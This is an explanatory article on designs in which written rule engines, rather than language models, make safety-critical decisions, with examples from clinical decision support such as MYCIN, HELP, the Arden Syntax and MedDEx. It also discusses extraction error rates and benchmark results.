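# Moving safety-critical decisions out of learned models into explicit rule systems

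## Why let written rules decide and a language model only explain

Engineers can build decision-making software by writing down rules or by training a model on examples. A rule engine is a program that applies written if-then rules to recorded facts, and it always returns the same result for the same facts. A language model is a learned model that reads and generates text, and its behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. In a hybrid system, the rule engine makes the decision and the language model handles the text before or after it. Most experience with the rule-based part comes from hospitals, where such programs belong to clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings or advice about a particular patient.

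Suppose a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, so the patient may bleed.

A hybrid system would handle that order in four steps:

1. Extract the facts. The system turns the record, or a conversation, into named values that the rules can read: new order, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole; current drug, warfarin. If the warfarin appears only in a typed note, a language model may do this part.
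2. Apply the rules. The engine compares the values with its rules, one of which covers this pair of drugs. It keeps a decision trace, a record of which rules fired, on which facts, with what result.
3. Alert or block. The doctor sees a warning or, if the hospital has chosen a stricter setting, cannot place the order.
4. Write the explanation. The language model turns the trace into a sentence or two for the doctor.

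By the fourth step the engine has already decided. A badly worded explanation can mislead the doctor, but it cannot cancel the warning.

### Who argues for the design

Anders makes this argument most plainly in *AI Can Predict. It Cannot Practice Medicine. That's an Architecture Problem*, where a deterministic engine issues the drug-interaction alert and the language model explains it to the clinician. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, and Anders is chief medical officer of Medicomp Systems, a software vendor with a commercial interest in hospitals accepting the argument.

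*Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains* (Kolli, 2025), a paper by an independent researcher, proposes a similar system, in which a neural network reads scans or sensor data and a layer of rules enforces dosage limits and regulations. The learned part has more influence on decisions in this design than in one where it only writes text. The paper's charts of accuracy against interpretability use synthetic data, so it argues for hybrids but provides no evidence that they work.

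In *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator* (2025), however, the academic physicians Hanna and Medford treat rule-based systems as an early stage. They expect agents, programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks, to take over much routine work under clinicians' supervision, while people still make the complex decisions.

### Where clinical rule engines came from

The rule half of the design is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on treating blood infections and meningitis, began in the spring of 1972, according to the *Preface* of *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe. The book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, traces the idea to MEDIPHOR, a project that warned of drug interactions. The team first wanted a program to watch antibiotic prescriptions and flag the bad ones. That required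 linking three hospital computers, so they built a consultant instead and had physicians type in the facts themselves, which later caused the team serious problems.

MYCIN kept its medical knowledge separate from the program that reasoned with it. The knowledge base held rules of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude there is evidence for C". The inference engine worked backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could establish it, and then to the facts those rules needed. The closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, reports 450 rules, about 1,000 further facts in tables and 120 possible organisms.

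Few of those rules were certain, so each carried a number, its certainty factor, for how much the evidence strengthened the conclusion. For supporting evidence, the number roughly corresponds to

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion beforehand and P(h|e) its probability given the evidence. Evidence that lifts a diagnosis from 0.2 to 0.6 would score 0.5, half of the possible gain. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that these were not true probabilities, because the experts also folded in the danger of leaving an infection untreated. The arithmetic was still fixed. A rule engine can hold uncertain knowledge and give identical answers to identical cases.

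*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the quality of MYCIN's advice on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious-disease faculty members, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth prescription. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had made each one or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

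MYCIN's prescriptions received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 (65%), compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, but neither did three of the faculty members or the original treatment. The best faculty member finished only two ratings behind MYCIN, so the result is stronger evidence that MYCIN matched specialists than that it surpassed them. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation. The test also began only after people had read the charts and compiled the facts.

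The work of entering each case helped end the MYCIN project. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, a busy physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. On a heavily loaded machine this could take 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the medical experts were also leaving, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and most physicians felt no need for help in choosing antibiotics. The team never tried MYCIN on the wards and stopped active work in late 1978. Within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

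A hospital in Salt Lake City avoided the typing problem. *The HELP Hospital Information System* (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, 1999) describes a visit by Homer Warner to a heart-surgery ward. A warning light was on, and a nurse was taking a blood pressure by hand because she could not interpret the computer's display. Doctors reviewed the data, concluded that blood was collecting around the patient's heart, and operated. Warner's group wanted a computer that would recognise the pattern itself next time.

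Gardner and colleagues date the HELP system at LDS Hospital to 1967, although Pryor, Gardner and colleagues (1983), in *The HELP System*, say work on its decision language began in 1975. HELP's rules ran automatically whenever relevant data reached the patient's record, so nobody had to start a consultation. For instance, when a blood potassium result of 6.2 milliequivalents per litre arrived, the system sent a message to the nurse's pager. By the late 1990s it ran in fourteen hospitals with over 3,900 beds. Gardner and colleagues also cite a study of reminders to give preventive antibiotics before surgery, in which compliance rose from 40% to 58% of suitable patients while wound infections fell from 1.8% to 0.9%. This is the developers' own summary of changes over time, and other improvements in surgical care may explain some of the fall in infections.

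HELP's rules were of little use to a hospital with a different computer system. A workshop at Columbia University's Arden Homestead addressed that problem in June 1989. *The arden syntax for medical logic modules* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993) describes the result, a common language for rules that can each stand alone. Its sample module concerns the drug trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and runs whenever the laboratory stores a count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. If the patient takes the drug, the latest count is below 1,000 per cubic millimetre and the count is falling, the module writes a caution. A warning about warfarin would need a separate module.

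Seventeen institutions were adopting the Arden Syntax in 1993, but it did not spread far. *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2011) lists the usual explanations, including the lack of a generally available compiler and the work of matching each module to local data. The standard is still maintained. In edition 3.0, the health-data standards organisation HL7 (2023) added support for FHIR, a modern format for exchanging health records.

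Doctors today mostly encounter rules in the software they use to place orders. Hanna and Medford list the familiar kinds: drug-interaction warnings, allergy checks and prompts to follow antibiotic guidelines. The warfarin alert is one such rule, and clinicians mostly override warnings of this kind.

### What the rules are supposed to guarantee

The case for letting rules decide comes down to four claims, and a hospital could check each of them separately.

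Repeatability is the easiest advantage of a rule system to test, because you can run the same chart through it a hundred times and count the different answers. Anders argues that an interaction check which catches a problem once and misses it the next time is unacceptable, and few clinicians would disagree. But a rule engine guarantees the same answer only if it receives the same facts. If a language model finds the word "warfarin" in a note on ninety-nine runs and overlooks it on one, the same chart will produce two different decisions. Repeatability also doesn't correct a bad rule. Warner (1978) admitted in *Decision-Making by Computer* that HELP's first decisions were no better than the logic that experts had supplied.

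Supporters also claim that people can read the rules. One could test this by asking clinicians to predict what a rule written by someone else will do in a given case. MYCIN's medical experts could easily examine and criticise individual rules, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*. Understanding how all 450 rules behave together is much harder. The team ultimately declined to publish the full set for physicians and students. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the rules "not readable as text" because they left out causes and mixed the decisive factors with conditions that merely set the context.

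A hospital can also test a new rule before using it, by running it on old charts to see where it fires. Arden modules have a field that marks them as in testing, research or production, or as expired. Learned models can go through trials too, but with rules, a checked result will hold for every later patient with the same facts, as long as nobody changes the rules. Good test results are still not proof. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that nobody could prove MYCIN's conclusions correct, because its rules of thumb carried no guarantees.

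The last claim is that a named person can answer for each rule. Pryor and Hripcsak describe a slot in each Arden module for the person who validates and installs it at that institution. The slot must be blank when a module moves to another hospital, so that the borrower has to enter a name and accept responsibility. After an injury, an investigator could look up who approved the warfarin rule. The name would not settle who is legally liable, which Anders calls the question that buyers ask least. The person named is also responsible only for the rule. The doctor still answers for going ahead with the order, and the slot does not identify who is responsible for the language model's wording.

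### Two doubts

Rules may omit knowledge that a safe decision requires. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, gives the example of telling MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of the untreated diarrhoea first. McCarthy expected a physician to notice, so the safety of the advice depended on knowledge outside the rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* records that he also entered amniotic fluid as the source of a male patient's sample, and MYCIN's input checks did not reject it.

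Automatic rules have the same difficulty, and no one is watching their input. A physician who looks up a potassium level will disregard a damaged sample, a result from four years ago, or an impossible reading of 56.6 millimoles per litre. Pryor and Hripcsak point out that a module lacks this judgement, so its writers must foresee every one of these cases. Likewise, if the warfarin rule reads only the two drug names, it gives the same result for a doctor who has already lowered the warfarin dose and booked a blood test as for one who has forgotten about the warfarin.

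The other doubt is whether the explanation will match the decision. MYCIN answered questions about its reasoning by displaying the rules themselves, which kept its explanations close to its decisions even when they were hard to read. A language model writes more fluently, but its training does not tie each sentence to the decision trace. Hanna and Medford list omissions and false additions among the known faults of AI-generated text in medical records. In the warfarin case, the model might attribute the alert to the patient's kidney function, which no rule had used. The doctor might then order a kidney test, find nothing wrong, and prescribe the antibiotic even though the alert was correct.

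## Turning records and conversations into facts a rule can read

The warfarin rule reads the new order and the patient's current drugs. The order comes from the ordering software as a coded entry. Warfarin may be listed in the hospital's medication table or appear only in a note, as "on Coumadin since the clot last spring". Coumadin is a brand of warfarin, but a rule that looks for the value "warfarin" will not find it in that sentence. People can write the same fact in many ways, so developers often use a language model for fact extraction, the first of the four steps. A system can therefore depend on a learned model for its facts even when rules make every decision.

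Hospital notes contain a lot of information that the tables in hospital databases lack. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC, a widely used public collection of hospital records, into tables. The summaries supplied ten times as many entries on patients' histories as MIMIC's existing tables, and home medications for more than twice as many admissions. MIMIC had no table for the drugs patients were taking when they left the hospital.

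### From a sentence to a value

Developers start by listing the facts that the rules use. They give each fact a type, such as a number, a date or a choice from a menu, and set its permitted values. Free wording is hard for rules to match. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), the reference answers contained 12 descriptions of pain. The model often produced a description too, but never in exactly the same words, so a rule that compared the wording would have failed every time. A menu with "burning", "stabbing" and "cramping" avoids this. Ordinary software can then check that each value has the right type and is on the menu. Schwethelm and colleagues' software rejects any output that breaks the format and makes the model try again.

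Negation is harder to check, because a note that says "denies nausea" contains the word "nausea" but means the opposite. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnosis system in which a second model pass compares each extracted fact with the note. This pass should reject "nausea" for a patient who denied it.

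A note may also never mention nausea. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues instructed the model to answer "no" both when a patient denied nausea and when the report left it out. That may be acceptable for predicting appendicitis, but it would be dangerous for the warfarin rule, because a patient whose note lists no blood thinner may still take one.

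In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) distinguished a documented "no" from missing information by allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "not documented" for 17 items. Murin used three differently worded prompts to ask a small version of GPT-5.4 the same questions about 6,500 discharge summaries. Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The wording therefore mostly affected whether the model treated missing information as a "no". Murin measured agreement, not accuracy, so all three prompts could have produced the same wrong answer.

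Dates and units need conversion. "Resolved yesterday" can't be interpreted without the date of the note. A single dose must also be distinguished from a daily one. In one of Schwethelm and colleagues' examples, a single dose of furosemide, a diuretic, came out as a daily dose. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children that accepts white-cell counts from 3 to 50 billion per litre. One of the paper's sample narratives gives a count of 7.7 cells per microlitre, which is a thousand times too low, but a check on the number alone would accept it. The same check would reject the correct figure of 7,700 per microlitre unless the software converted it first.

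Sources can also contradict each other. Schwethelm and colleagues compared the sex recorded in each summary with the hospital's table and found 122 admissions where the two differed. Most of these patients had notes about gender identity or transition, so a program that overwrote one entry with the other would have lost information. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) uses language models to match statements in notes with table entries and look for such conflicts, but someone still has to decide which source a rule should use.

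### The right type and the wrong value

A value can pass every one of these checks and still be false. Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, describe this problem in their own system, a Danish chatbot that guides citizens through an 11-page guideline on what to do after close contact with someone who has Covid-19. They wrote the guideline as a Dynamic Condition Response graph, a diagram of activities linked by rules about which must come first, which become obligatory and which no longer apply. A conversation goes like this:

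1. The rule engine selects a question that the guideline still requires and whose preconditions hold.
2. The citizen picks an option or types an answer.
3. For a typed answer, the language model receives the question, the other open questions and their permitted values. It returns a value for the current question, and sometimes values for other questions that the same answer seems to settle.
4. Software checks the type of the value. If the check fails, the chatbot asks again, up to a fixed number of times.
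5. The engine records the value and works out which questions are now open. The citizen must confirm any value that the model inferred for another question before the engine records it.

In the demonstration, the chatbot asks whether the citizen lives with the infected person. The citizen types "No way, it is my neighbor", and the model returns "No". If someone else typed "only at weekends", either "Yes" or "No" would pass the type check, because both are permitted values. The engine would then apply the guideline correctly, but possibly to the wrong living arrangement. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine cannot reject a value that is "correctly typed yet incorrectly inferred". The language component also returns no confidence score, so the software cannot set doubtful answers aside.

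Below each typed answer, the chatbot shows how it interpreted the words, and the citizen can click a pencil to correct the interpretation. This is the main protection against errors, but it works only if the citizen notices them. The prototype runs, but Chalkidis and colleagues have not yet measured how often it misinterprets answers. They plan to test it on invented cases that case workers have reviewed.

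### How often models get facts wrong

The most detailed count comes from Schwethelm and colleagues, who used two inexpensive Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Three doctors compared the output with the original summaries and made 13,744 judgements. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies, excluding 992 items that the doctors marked as ambiguous, nearly all of them in medication lists. The doctors found 231 omissions, 157 wrong details such as doses or categories, 42 changes of meaning and 14 invented details.

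Omissions were therefore about sixteen times as common as inventions. They are also harder to notice when a rule issues warnings, because the doctor sees no alert if the model misses warfarin, whereas an invented warfarin entry triggers an alert the doctor can check.

Details that models invent tend to be small and plausible. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which extracts events from mental-health records, reports cases where the model added "twice a day" to a drug when the note gave no dosing.

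Schipper and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 14B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, on 236 Dutch emergency reports. It extracted 16 signs and symptoms with 91.0% accuracy under short instructions and 92.9% under longer ones. Two emergency physicians who did the same task scored 96.1% and 95.1%. The model's accuracy varied widely between facts. With the longer instructions, it was 99% accurate on tenderness at the spot typical of appendicitis, but only 67% on how the pain began, where the physicians scored 96% and 98%. In two reports with no information about how the pain began, it answered "acute" or "gradual" anyway.

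In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports for endometriosis, a 20-billion-parameter model was 97.3% accurate on dates and 92.7% on numbers, but less accurate on categories and free text. These are all small or inexpensive models, so larger ones may score higher. The results suggest that a hospital should ask for the accuracy on each fact its rules use, because a model with a good average can still be very unreliable on one of them.

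### How the errors add up

Suppose a rule needs six facts, and the model extracts each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six are right is

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886,

or about 89%. Roughly one case in nine would contain at least one wrong fact. To get all six right in 99% of cases, the model would need about 99.8% accuracy on each.

Real errors tend to cluster. A badly written passage can spoil several facts at once, and a skipped line in a medication list loses the drug, dose and schedule together. In Schwethelm and colleagues' results on physical examinations, doctors judged about 17 items per case and found 95.2% of items correct. If errors were independent, only about 43% of cases would have been entirely correct, but 80.7% were. For past medical history, with about 12 items per case and the same accuracy per item, the expected figure would be about 55%,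 but the doctors found 72.8%. Some of the gap arises because cases vary in length, but clustered errors probably explain much of it.

When errors bunch in the same cases, more cases are free of errors than the simple formula predicts, but the others each contain several. Those multiple errors weaken any safeguard that uses one extracted fact to check another. Errors can also repeat across patients. A model that misreads a local abbreviation will misread it in every note that contains it.

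Many extraction errors don't change the decision. If a rule fires when potassium is above 6.0, misreading 6.2 as 6.4 has no effect, but misreading it as 5.9 stops the rule from firing. Extracting the wrong warfarin dose doesn't affect a rule that checks only drug names.

Schipper and colleagues measured the effect on decisions by feeding the extracted facts for 68 patients into an existing model that predicts appendicitis. They scored the model by how often it ranked a patient with appendicitis above one without. It scored 0.911 with Qwen's facts under the longer instructions and 0.871 under the shorter ones, compared with 0.917 and 0.924 with the two physicians' facts. This learned model adds up evidence from many signs, so one wrong value usually shifts its result only a little, but the same mistake can change the answer of a rule that requires every condition to hold.

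### PRISM: a patient interview with written rules

*PRISM*, a 2025 workshop paper by Ahuja, Agarwal and colleagues, presents a hybrid system that interviews patients who have abdominal pain. Three gastroenterologists at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi wrote and validated its 17 questions, which lead to 29 possible diagnoses. The first questions screen for emergencies, and the system sends patients with an injury, a danger sign or a pain score above 8 to the emergency department.

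One small language model rephrases each question in a friendlier way. A second, Qwen 2.5 14B, matches the patient's reply to the permitted answers. For example, it matches "a constant dull ache" with occasional "sharp, stabbing pains" to two of those answers. After the last question, a rule-based program ranks the diagnoses by how many of their criteria the answers meet.

Specialists wrote 20 simulated patients for the test, with 322 questions and answers. Extraction scored 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines how many of the extracted items are right with how many of the right items the model found. Giving the model a long list of medical synonyms lowered the score to 0.94. PRISM placed the expected diagnosis in its top five for 80% of patients, while the best small models working alone managed 65%. (The abstract in the workshop's listing of *PRISM* gives 85% instead of 80%.)

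Ahuja and colleagues also report 100%, but they get that figure by giving all diagnoses with equal scores the same rank. In their illustration, the "top five" ranks contain ten diagnoses, a third of the list. The 80% is the fairer comparison, at 16 patients against 13. The models working alone also did not receive the physicians' rules. The result supports giving a small model a narrow job, but it cannot show how PRISM would handle real patients, who ramble and contradict themselves. Even in the simulation, the system could not match a plain "No" to the menu option "None".

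### What to do with a doubtful value

The most cautious choice is to let rules read only structured data. In a chatbot, this means offering buttons instead of a text box, so there is no free text for a language model to misread. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that citizens must then fit their situation into the official categories themselves. In a hospital, the rule can't use anything that staff wrote only in notes. People also make mistakes when they fill in fields. The human extractor in *Who Fails Where?* rarely misunderstood a report, but often entered data wrongly, for example by failing to split a three-part measurement across three fields.

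Asking the model again fixes a broken format but may well return the same plausible mistake, whereas asking the person can supply information that the text lacks. Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, built a prototype that advises pharmacy customers about emergency contraceptive pills. An early version took the first match when a customer's words resembled several entries in its list of allergies, such as potato starch and corn starch. They added a search tool that returns all the close matches, and the model should then ask the customer which one applies. They have not formally evaluated the prototype.

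A system can also treat the value as unknown. Bateni and Abdolali's software records a body temperature outside 35 to 42 °C as missing rather than moving it to the nearest limit, and it calculates two standard appendicitis scores only when it has every input. The software's final decision comes from a learned classifier that can handle missing values, but a written rule needs an explicit instruction for them. If the warfarin rule is only "if the patient takes warfarin, warn", an unknown value produces no warning, just as if the patient did not take the drug.

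Of these remedies, only human confirmation can catch a well-formed value that misstates what the person meant. It takes time, and people may approve values without reading them. None of these studies compares the four remedies on the same cases, so the choice has to depend on how much harm a mistake could do. For the warfarin rule, a hospital could trust the medication table when it lists warfarin, have the model search the notes when it does not, and ask the doctor whenever a note mentions a blood thinner missing from the table. This would limit the questions to patients for whom the answer could change the decision, but it would still miss a patient whose warfarin the model overlooked in the notes.

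## How a rule engine reaches a decision

Once the facts have names and values, the engine can apply its rules to them. Suppose a hospital writes three rules for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. They block the order if the patient takes warfarin, has severe kidney impairment, or has a recorded allergy to sulfonamides, the drug family that includes sulfamethoxazole:

```
when the new order is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole:
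    warfarin rule:  if takes_warfarin = yes        then BLOCK
    kidney rule:    if creatinine_clearance < 15   then BLOCK
    allergy rule:   if sulfonamide_allergy = yes   then BLOCK
    default:        if no rule has blocked         then ALLOW
```

Creatinine clearance measures how quickly the kidneys filter the blood, in millilitres per minute. The limit of 15 is only an illustration, and a real hospital might warn about warfarin instead of blocking the order.

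Take a patient who uses warfarin and has a clearance of 48, and whose allergy field is empty. The order triggers the engine, which tests each condition against the patient's facts, a step that programmers call matching. The warfarin rule fires. The kidney rule does not, and the engine cannot settle the allergy rule. One BLOCK is enough, so the engine refuses the order and records a decision trace:

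```
order       trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole
fired       warfarin rule   takes_warfarin = yes (medication table)
not fired   kidney rule     creatinine_clearance = 48, limit 15
undecided   allergy rule    sulfonamide_allergy = unknown
decision    BLOCK, because of the warfarin rule
```

A doctor who reads this trace can see that stopping the warfarin would still leave an open question about allergy.

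### Unknown values

The missing allergy record makes no difference to this patient, because the warfarin alone settles the decision. For a patient who has never taken warfarin, no rule fires and the default line allows the order, as if the empty field meant "no allergy". Programmers call this the closed-world assumption. It works for a flight timetable, where a flight that is not listed does not exist, but it is unsafe for an allergy record. The hospital can replace the default with two lines:

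```
    if no rule has blocked and a rule is undecided    then ASK
    if no rule has blocked and every rule is settled  then ALLOW
```

The engine now asks about the allergy only when the answer could change the decision.

### When rules disagree

The three rules cannot contradict each other, because all of them block orders. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that allows the drug if an infectious-disease specialist has approved it. For a warfarin patient with an approval, one rule blocks the order and another allows it.

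Under a priority order, the highest-ranked matching rule wins. *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (Kiruluta, 2025) proposes priorities for settling disagreements between a decision tree and a language model. In the antibiotic example, if the specialist's approval ranks first, the patient on warfarin gets the drug. So does a patient with a sulfonamide allergy, even if the specialist considered only the warfarin.

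Many systems instead block an action if any rule prohibits it. The order of the rules then doesn't matter, and nobody can cancel a block by adding a permission elsewhere. But the specialist's approval can never lift a block either.

A more precise solution is to write the exception into the one rule it should change:

```
    warfarin rule:  if takes_warfarin = yes
                    and not (specialist_approved = yes
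                             and not bled_recently = yes)
                    then BLOCK
```

An approval now lifts the warfarin block unless the patient has bled recently, and it has no effect on the allergy rule. Legal texts often have more layers of exceptions than this. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) models an insurance clause that excludes damage done to reach a defective part. The clause restores this cover for projects of at least £100 million, removes it if the defect is in the design, and restores it again for projects of at least £500 million.

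Engineers can look for contradictions in the rules before any order arrives. Halpern and Weissman's *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies* shows that a program can quickly check whether a set of permissions and prohibitions is consistent if people write them in a restricted logical language.

Rules can also leave a choice open. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, turned an airline's baggage policy into logic and found two or three permissible answers in 94 of 300 cases, because the policy did not specify which bag a passenger could check for free. They told the program to choose the cheapest answer, which is sensible but adds to the airline's rules.

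### Chains, tables and graphs

In a chain, the conclusion of one rule becomes a fact for the next. A laboratory rule might conclude "severe kidney impairment" from a clearance below 15, and the rules for a dozen drugs could then use that conclusion. The hospital can change the limit in one place, but a mistake there affects all twelve drugs.

A decision table lists combinations of conditions with their results:

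| Takes warfarin | Clearance below 15 | Sulfonamide allergy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | any | any | BLOCK |
| no | yes | any | BLOCK |
| no | no | yes | BLOCK |
| no | no | unknown | ASK |
| no | no | no | ALLOW |

Gaps are easy to spot in this form. No row covers a patient whose warfarin status is unknown, for example.

In a decision graph, the engine starts with one question and follows the branch that fits each answer until it reaches an endpoint. Many guidelines are already flowcharts, so a graph can stay close to its source. But the engine reads only the facts along its path. If the first question is about warfarin, the engine blocks our patient's order at once, and the trace doesn't show that the allergy record is missing.

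### What determinism guarantees

A rule engine in any of these forms gives the same result each time it receives the same inputs, so people can test it thoroughly. Three conditions that can each be true, false or unknown give 27 combinations, and a programmer can run all of them and show the results to a pharmacist. Twenty such conditions give about 3.5 billion combinations, so larger systems need selected test cases or logical proofs.

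Simpson and colleagues, who write for Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine, guarantee only that the engine executes the rules correctly. The guarantee does not cover the facts, the choice of source text, or the translation of that text into rules.

Wrong rules can even pass a test. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public collections of rule-application problems, including *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026). In one *DeonticBench* tax case, Alice is entitled to a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her dependent father, Bob. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out. It returns the correct total of $4,000 every time it runs, but the same logic would apparently give a taxpayer without dependants no exemption.

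In another collection, RuleArena, the program that produced the answer key for tax problems ignored an instruction to enter zero whenever a subtraction came out negative, which made 27 of 300 answers wrong. The answer key listed a $387 refund for one taxpayer who owed $703. Rerunning the program would not have revealed the mistake, so testers need to compare the trace with the source text as well as check the final answer.

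### MedDEx: small models with guideline rules

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested this division of labour with MedDEx, a system that chooses treatments according to clinical guidelines. For each guideline they built a "rule pack" with a list of conditions P, formulas F for facts that need calculation, and a decision graph G. A language model M then handles a patient record x together with the rule executor R:

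1. Read: (ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P). The model fills in values ŝ for the conditions and collects raw evidence e, such as the size of a tumour.
2. Calculate: s = ŝ ∪ F(e). The formulas turn the evidence into further facts, such as the stage of a cancer, and add them to the patient's state s.
3. Execute: O = R(s). The executor follows the graph to the set O of decisions that the guideline permits.
4. Write: y = M(WRITE, x, s, G_O). The model writes the answer y from the record, the state and the guideline text for those decisions.

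If the guideline permits several decisions, the model chooses among them, so the rules do not always have the last word.

In one of the paper's cases, a surgeon had removed a 1.8-centimetre lung tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. The formulas used the extracted facts to calculate the stage as T1bN1M0, where T describes the tumour, N the lymph nodes and M distant spread. The executor then went through nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order. The first five require distant spread, which this patient did not have, and the sixth, treatment after surgery, matched. Within that scenario, the model recommended the drug osimertinib for at least three years, as the patient's clinician had done. LCAgent, a rival system, missed the cancerous lymph node and recorded the wrong stage.

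The order of the scenarios matters. The fifth matches any cancer with distant spread, so moving it to the top would stop the executor from reaching the four more specific ones.

Lu and colleagues used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 53 decision trees, and MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases based on 440 guidelines. With the model Qwen3-8B, MedDEx compared with three methods that leave the decision to the model as follows:

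| Method | MEGA-CDP conclusion score | MEGA-CDP calls per case | MedGUIDE accuracy | MedGUIDE calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 83.2% | 1.0 | 68.8% | 1.0 |
| MedAgents (several model "specialists" confer) | 77.2% | 20.5 | 69.4% | 20.7 |
| MA-RAG (repeated searches of the guideline) | 83.7% | 5.9 | 69.3% | 1.1 |
| MedDEx | 96.3% | 2.3 | 69.7% | 2.0 |

The large gain on MEGA-CDP needs careful interpretation because the test strongly favours a program that follows trees, even though every method received the same guideline knowledge. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to convert each guideline into a decision tree and then invent a patient for each path through it. The correct answer is the end of the path, and MedDEx compiles its rules from these same trees. The conclusion score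 also averages a model judge's ratings from 1 to 5, so 96.3% is not the share of patients with the right answer.

On MedGUIDE, MedDEx scored less than half a point higher than the best competing method. Lu and colleagues explain this small gain by noting that the rules often leave several options. MedDEx needed a tenth as many model calls as MedAgents, but a method that made only one call scored less than one point below MedDEx.

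The third benchmark, LungCURE, is closer to clinical practice. It contains 1,000 real lung-cancer cases in Chinese and English, with the plans the treating clinicians wrote. MedDEx found the exact cancer stage more often than any rival, but in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language. An exact match requires all three parts of the stage (T, N and M) to be right. With Qwen2.5-7B in English, MedDEx got T right in 52% of cases, N in 71% and M in 67%.

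MedDEx's treatment plans agreed best with the clinicians' in five of the six combinations of model and language. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Chinese, where MedDEx scored lower than LCAgent, another hybrid system, which uses rules to choose the treatment scenario. When both systems received the correct stage, LCAgent scored 65.6 and MedDEx 60.9. When they had to work out the stage themselves, LCAgent scored 57.4 and MedDEx 53.9, barely above the 53.4 of a plain prompt.

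### How much the rules contributed

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of MedDEx one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B on the English cases. When the model, rather than the rules, chose the scenario, agreement with the clinicians' plans fell by 4.7 points if the system was given the correct stage and by 3.2 points if it had only the record. Letting the model determine the stage cut exact staging accuracy from 26.9% to 8.1% but lowered plan agreement by only 1.3 points, evidently because many staging errors don't change the treatment.

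Replacing free-text patient profiles with named values improved plan agreement by about nine points, while having rules calculate the stage added about two. In another test, the same executor received a free-text profile and the model's own guess at the stage, and the share of cases in which it chose the same scenario as the clinician dropped from 67.0% to 24.7%. A large part of MedDEx's advantage therefore comes from the facts the rules receive. The tested version also filled in defaults for missing values, so the results provide little evidence about a system that asks for them instead.

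The fairest comparison of rules and models gave both the same patient facts and the correct stage. The rules matched the clinician's scenario in 79.9% of cases, while the best prompt, which included the guideline's entry rules word for word, matched it in 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help, and adding nine worked examples lowered its score to 35.4%. Most of the gap came from patients with distant spread, where the rules scored 86.8% and the best prompt 52.1%. A keyword program inferred the reference scenarios from the clinicians' plans, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers.

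### Whether stronger models need the engine

Lu and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the rules but did not test either as a decision-maker. Other work from 2026 suggests that stronger models have closed much of the gap on short problems with complete facts, but less of it on problems where many rules interact.

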